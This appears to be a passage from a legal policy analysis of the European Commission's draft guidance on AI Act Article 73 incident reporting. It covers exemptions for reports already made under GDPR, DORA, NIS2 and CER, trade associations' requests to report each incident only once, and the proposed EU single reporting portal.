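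AFME objects that updates, replacements and configuration changes are a normal part of incident response. It wants the Commission to limit the prohibition to action that "may significantly affect" an investigation. But the legislators wrote "may affect", and the Commission cannot add "significantly", just as it cannot add "on a large scale" to the definition of a fundamental-rights incident. The extra word would also let the provider judge the importance of evidence about its own product.

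The rule is less of an obstacle than AFME suggests, because the provider only has to inform the authority before making the change, not wait for permission. If a model update has made a recruitment tool biased, the provider can send the authority a short message and restore the old version a few minutes later. It could also include that message in its incomplete first report. Article 73(6) requires corrective action without delay, so the legislators cannot have meant providers to leave a dangerous system running while the authority reviews the report. The rule also does not prevent deployers from switching a system off, and Article 26(5) requires them to suspend its use if they have reason to believe that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

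AFME's case is stronger when even a short message would come too late. Many companies use software that automatically returns to an earlier version when it detects a fault, even at night. On a strict reading of paragraph 43, this changes the configuration of the component involved before anyone has informed the authority. The Commission could deal with such cases without changing the legal test, because software can often be copied exactly. If the provider keeps the faulty version, its settings and its logs, so that an investigator can reproduce the failure, returning to the earlier version should not affect the evaluation of the causes.

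Such copies are not always enough. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, the code of practice for general-purpose models recognises that companies cannot rely only on reconstructing information after an incident. A system that takes in live data may behave differently when an engineer restarts it a week later, so the provider has to record the system's inputs and actions as they occur.

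In AFME's example of the recruitment tool, the most important evidence is the faulty version of the underlying model, which its developer may replace or withdraw at any time. Article 73(6) binds the tool's provider but not the model's developer. The provider can protect itself with a contract that requires the developer to keep old versions available, or at least to announce their removal in advance.

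## Whether a report under another EU law should be enough

A bank whose credit-scoring system fails may have to report the failure to a financial supervisor, a data-protection authority and, under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority. Parliament and the Council expected some of this duplication and wrote two exemptions into Article 73. Fundamental-rights incidents must still be reported under both exemptions.

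### The two exemptions

Article 73(9) covers Annex III systems whose providers already have an "equivalent" reporting duty under another EU law, but the Act does not define "equivalent". Article 73(10) covers medical devices and does not require the other duty to be equivalent, probably because the EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to report within 2, 10 or 15 days, the same limits as in the AI Act.

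Suppose a diagnostic app misses a melanoma and the patient dies. The manufacturer reports the death only under the medical device regulation. If the app misses melanomas mainly in patients with dark skin, the manufacturer may also have to report a fundamental-rights incident under the AI Act, to an authority that each member state chooses for this purpose.

In the draft, the European Commission applies the exemptions to three other laws: the CER Directive on critical entities such as grid operators, the NIS2 Directive on network security, and DORA, a regulation on financial firms' digital resilience. It leaves for later the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which covers the security of digital products.

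| Law or product | What providers must still report under Article 73 | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| CER | Only fundamental-rights incidents, for AI in infrastructure and for banks and central government bodies that must report under CER | 57 |
| NIS2 | Only fundamental-rights incidents, for AI in infrastructure and for banks and central government bodies that must report under NIS2 | 60 |
| DORA | Only fundamental-rights incidents, for credit scoring and for the pricing of life and health insurance | 61 |
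| Medical devices | Only fundamental-rights incidents | 40, 65 |
| Machinery, lifts, toys | All serious incidents, perhaps on top of a report under product law (details postponed) | 66 |
| Vehicles, aviation, marine equipment | Nothing | 67 |
| GDPR, CRA | Postponed | 64 |

Paragraph 64 also lists NIS2 among the overlaps that the Commission will explain later, although paragraph 60 appears to settle the matter.

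The AI Omnibus has made the entry for machinery out of date. For medical devices, toys and lifts, it lets the Commission limit the AI Act where product law has similar AI-specific requirements, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A general duty to report accidents with toys is not specific to AI, so this power probably does not affect Article 73.

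The device makers' trade association MedTech Europe (2026) went further in *Digital Omnibus Consultation*, asking legislators to move medical devices to the part of Annex I that contains vehicles and aircraft. It made the request in a March 2026 filing on the Omnibus proposals, separate from the consultation on Article 73. On the Commission's reading in paragraph 67, the move would have ended even the reports on fundamental rights.

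### What equivalence should mean

The Commission gives no test of equivalence in the draft. It describes each law's reporting duty and then declares that the exemption applies.

For infrastructure failures, NIS2 compares well with the AI Act. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a day earlier than the AI Act's two-day limit. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. NIS2 also covers incidents that could have caused severe disruption but did not, and the disruption need not be irreversible.

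However, the report goes to a cybersecurity authority or a national incident response team, whose task is to protect networks and services, not to check an AI product that other customers also use. As worded, Article 73 also seems to exempt the provider from investigating an incident it need not report, because Article 73(6) requires an investigation "following the reporting" of a serious incident. The market surveillance authority's seven-day deadline to act likewise runs from the notification. Other articles still require the provider to correct a system that breaches the Act.

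Some incidents could also be reportable under neither law. Suppose a grid operator builds its own control system, and the system switches on a power line while a technician is repairing it. The technician dies, but no customer loses power. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, so the operator may have nothing to report under that law. Under paragraph 60, the operator would not have to report the death itself under the AI Act either.

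The Commission could avoid this by applying the exemption only to incidents that the other law covers. A reporting duty is hardly equivalent for an incident it doesn't cover. The Commission already uses "insofar as" for banks and public bodies in paragraph 57, and its questionnaire let respondents call a law "sometimes" equivalent.

### The case for reporting once

AFME wants companies to report each incident only once. The practical argument for this is strong. In the first hours after a failure, the people who understand the system have to repair it. If they must also describe the failure to three authorities, on three forms and by three deadlines, the repair may take longer and the accounts may contradict each other. The legislators accepted the principle when they wrote the two exemptions.

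AFME takes the principle much further, rating the reporting duties in DORA, the GDPR and the CRA as "always" equivalent to Article 73. It cannot identify any incident outside those three laws that would require an AI Act report, except fundamental-rights incidents, and it believes reporting these would duplicate GDPR reports. It therefore asks the Commission to extend the exemption to "breaches to fundamental rights which are covered by GDPR".

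BSA also wants to avoid "duplicative, overlapping reporting" under AI and cybersecurity laws, and links this to the EU's wider simplification agenda. But in its press release, BSA does not name any law as equivalent or ask the Commission to exempt fundamental-rights incidents. Common forms and definitions might satisfy much of its request.

The Commission asked about each law separately, but AFME gives the same explanation for all three, that together they cover everything. Even if they do, each law alone may miss most incidents.

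The answer on the GDPR would have the largest effect, since almost every provider is subject to it, if only for its staff and customer records. If the GDPR's reporting duty were always equivalent, almost every provider of an Annex III system would be exempt from reporting deaths, injuries and damage to infrastructure. For example, the maker of faulty ambulance dispatch software would not have to report a caller's death, even though no data-protection authority would learn of it from a GDPR report. AFME understandably overlooked such cases, since software in wholesale banking rarely injures anyone.

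The purpose of the AI Act is a reason for separate reports, though neither trade association argues for them. A financial supervisor who receives a DORA report learns that one bank had a problem, whereas a market surveillance authority can check whether the same model is failing at other banks and order the provider to correct it everywhere.

### Testing the case with the postcode model

If AFME is right, the GDPR already requires a lender to report discrimination like that of the postcode-based loan model in paragraph 62.

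Article 33 of the GDPR requires a report only after a "personal data breach", which the GDPR defines as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The Commission's example involves no such breach. The model can discriminate even when the applicants' records are accurate, complete and well protected. The lender may well violate the GDPR's rules on fairness or automated decisions, but the GDPR does not require companies to report those violations to the authority.

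DORA does not fill the gap, because it concerns incidents that compromise the security of a financial firm's systems. The Commission seems to have confused this point, since its questionnaire describes the cases in paragraphs 62 and 63 as incidents that require a report under DORA. Paragraph 63 concerns a tool that infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises people's insurance premiums, which is not a security failure either.

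AFME gives a better example of overlap. A fault in a credit-scoring system's data feeds makes information about clients from one area incomplete or inaccurate, so the system repeatedly misjudges their credit risk. If the fault is a security failure that altered or lost personal data, Article 33 of the GDPR could apply, most clearly when an intruder is involved.

| Event in a bank's credit-scoring system | GDPR, Article 33 | DORA, Article 19 | AI Act, Article 73 |
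|---|---|---|---|
| The model rejects people by postcode, as designed | No | No | Yes, according to paragraph 62 |
| A faulty data feed garbles records from one area | Possibly | If it is a major incident | Yes, if enough people are affected |
| An intruder alters thousands of applicants' records, and the model wrongly rejects them | Yes | If it is a major incident | Probably |

In the last case, the bank could have to file three reports on the same event, so AFME's complaint is fair. The market surveillance authority would also have to pass the AI Act report on to the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which may include the data-protection authority that already has the bank's GDPR report.

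The Commission still cannot grant the exemption. Article 73(9) limits reporting to fundamental-rights incidents, so it expressly still requires the reports that AFME wants to drop. Only Parliament and the Council could change that, by amending the Act. But the Commission could let a provider submit its GDPR notification as the incomplete first report that Article 73(5) allows, and add the AI-specific details later.

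### Infrastructure: serious but not reportable

In paragraphs 17 and 18 of the draft, the Commission explains when an incident reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act. An AI system must have caused it, and the disruption must be severe and irreversible. Paragraph 17 covers a provider that has itself reported the incident under NIS2, and paragraph 18 covers one that learns of a customer's report.

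Paragraphs 57 and 60 then exempt AI systems in the same sectors from all reports except those on fundamental rights. The Commission reasons that digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity are subject to CER and NIS2. A provider could therefore conclude from paragraph 18 that it has a serious incident, only to find in paragraph 60 that it need not report it.

The two passages are technically consistent, because an event can be a serious incident without being reportable. But under Article 73(9), the test is whether the provider has an equivalent reporting duty, not whether its customer's sector does. The confusion appears to arise because the Commission leaves out the word "providers" when it summarises the rule in paragraph 56.

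Suppose a small software firm sells a load-shedding system, which decides whose electricity to cut when supply is short. The system fails and destroys a substation that will take years to replace. The grid operator reports this under NIS2, but the software firm is not subject to NIS2 or CER. Article 73 requires the firm to report within two days, but paragraph 60 exempts it from reporting.

The Act should prevail. Otherwise, the special two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would apply to little beyond regulated products such as boilers. If a grid operator had developed the AI system itself, it would be the provider and could rely on its NIS2 report.

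The Commission's account of CER is also too broad. CER applies only to entities that a member state has identified as critical, and its Article 8 exempts banks and digital infrastructure from the reporting duty. For banks, DORA's reporting duty replaces the one in NIS2.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) repeats the sector-based reading in a summary for companies. The firm welcomes the "much-needed clarity" on duplicate reports and describes the exemption as applying to systems "in sectors" with their own reporting duties. A software vendor that relied on this summary could wrongly conclude that it is exempt.

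### The bank and its software vendor

Paragraph 61 mistakenly treats AI systems as financial entities, a term that covers companies such as banks but not their software. The Commission limits reporting on AI systems for credit scoring and insurance to incidents involving fundamental rights, insofar as the systems "are considered financial entities". AFME proposes the wording "ICT systems deployed by financial entities" instead.

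This corrects the category but changes the rule, because it would make the exemption depend on who uses the system. If a bank buys a scoring model, the vendor is the provider. DORA requires the bank, but not the vendor, to report major incidents, so the vendor has no exemption under Article 73(9). A bank that builds its own model is both provider and financial entity, so the exemption applies to it. The Commission should refer to "providers that are financial entities subject to DORA".

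AFME also asks for confirmation that a developer can rely on an equivalent report under a law such as DORA. The Act allows this only if the developer is itself subject to that law. Many vendors will be subject to the CRA, which AFME also describes as always equivalent. But the CRA requires reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, not of wrong or discriminatory scores.

In finance, the vendor's position will rarely matter, because most serious incidents with a credit model will concern fundamental rights, and the provider must report those whether it is the bank or the vendor. The exemption matters more in infrastructure, where the likely harms are physical.

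In both fields, an incident that the vendor had to report could stop being reportable because the vendor did not respond. When a vendor can't be reached, its duties pass to the deployer, and a bank could then argue that its own status under DORA now decides whether the incident is reportable. The Commission should rule this out.

### Matching the reports

If several reports remain necessary, authorities should at least be able to see that they concern the same event. The Commission's reporting template has sections for administrative information, the AI system, the incident, the provider's analysis and additional comments. AFME asks for a field for the reference numbers of related reports, such as a GDPR notification. This would take almost no effort and would help authorities avoid counting one failure twice.

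The number may not exist yet when the provider sends its first report, because the provider must report a widespread infringement within two days, while the GDPR allows 72 hours. So the field should be optional at first, and the provider could fill it in later.

AFME also wants fields for the categories of data involved, the legal basis for processing them, any automated decision-making, the latest data-protection impact assessment, and the relationship between the companies that handle the data. These would make the form longer, and a software vendor often could not fill them in, because the bank that uses the system usually decides on the legal basis and carries out the assessment. AFME asks for a secure way to attach logs and details of model and dataset versions, which would be more useful for finding the cause of a failure.

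### The single entry point

AFME wants any future EU reporting hub to accept AI Act reports, and financial authorities to help forward duplicate DORA reports. The Commission proposed such a hub on 19 November 2025, twelve days after the consultation closed. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend data and cybersecurity laws. The Digital Omnibus is separate from the AI Omnibus, which is already in force.

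Under the proposal, companies would send incident reports to one portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would forward them to national authorities. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the affected laws as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, CER, the CRA and eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. The list does not include the AI Act. The telecoms company Telefónica, in *Regulatory Simplification*, describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included".

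In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the portal to cover the AI Act as well. The paper is about the Digital Omnibus and was not a response to the Article 73 consultation.

Even a portal that accepted AI Act reports would not by itself deliver what AFME means by reporting once, because a bank could upload everything in one place and still have to write three different reports. The law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal changes only how NIS2 reports are submitted, and that the events that require a report, its contents and the deadlines stay the same. *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* reports that financial firms have made a similar point.

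Member states have since rejected the single portal. Several objected to its complexity and its risks to national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position replaces the portal with an entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Denmark told the Council that it would have preferred more simplification.

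White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council also wants more harmonised notifications and rules for cross-border incidents. Negotiations could not begin until Parliament had agreed its own position. It had not done so by 22 October, and no later agreement is known. Parliament could still propose adding the AI Act. Without that change, a bank would send its DORA and GDPR reports through a national entry point and its AI Act report separately.
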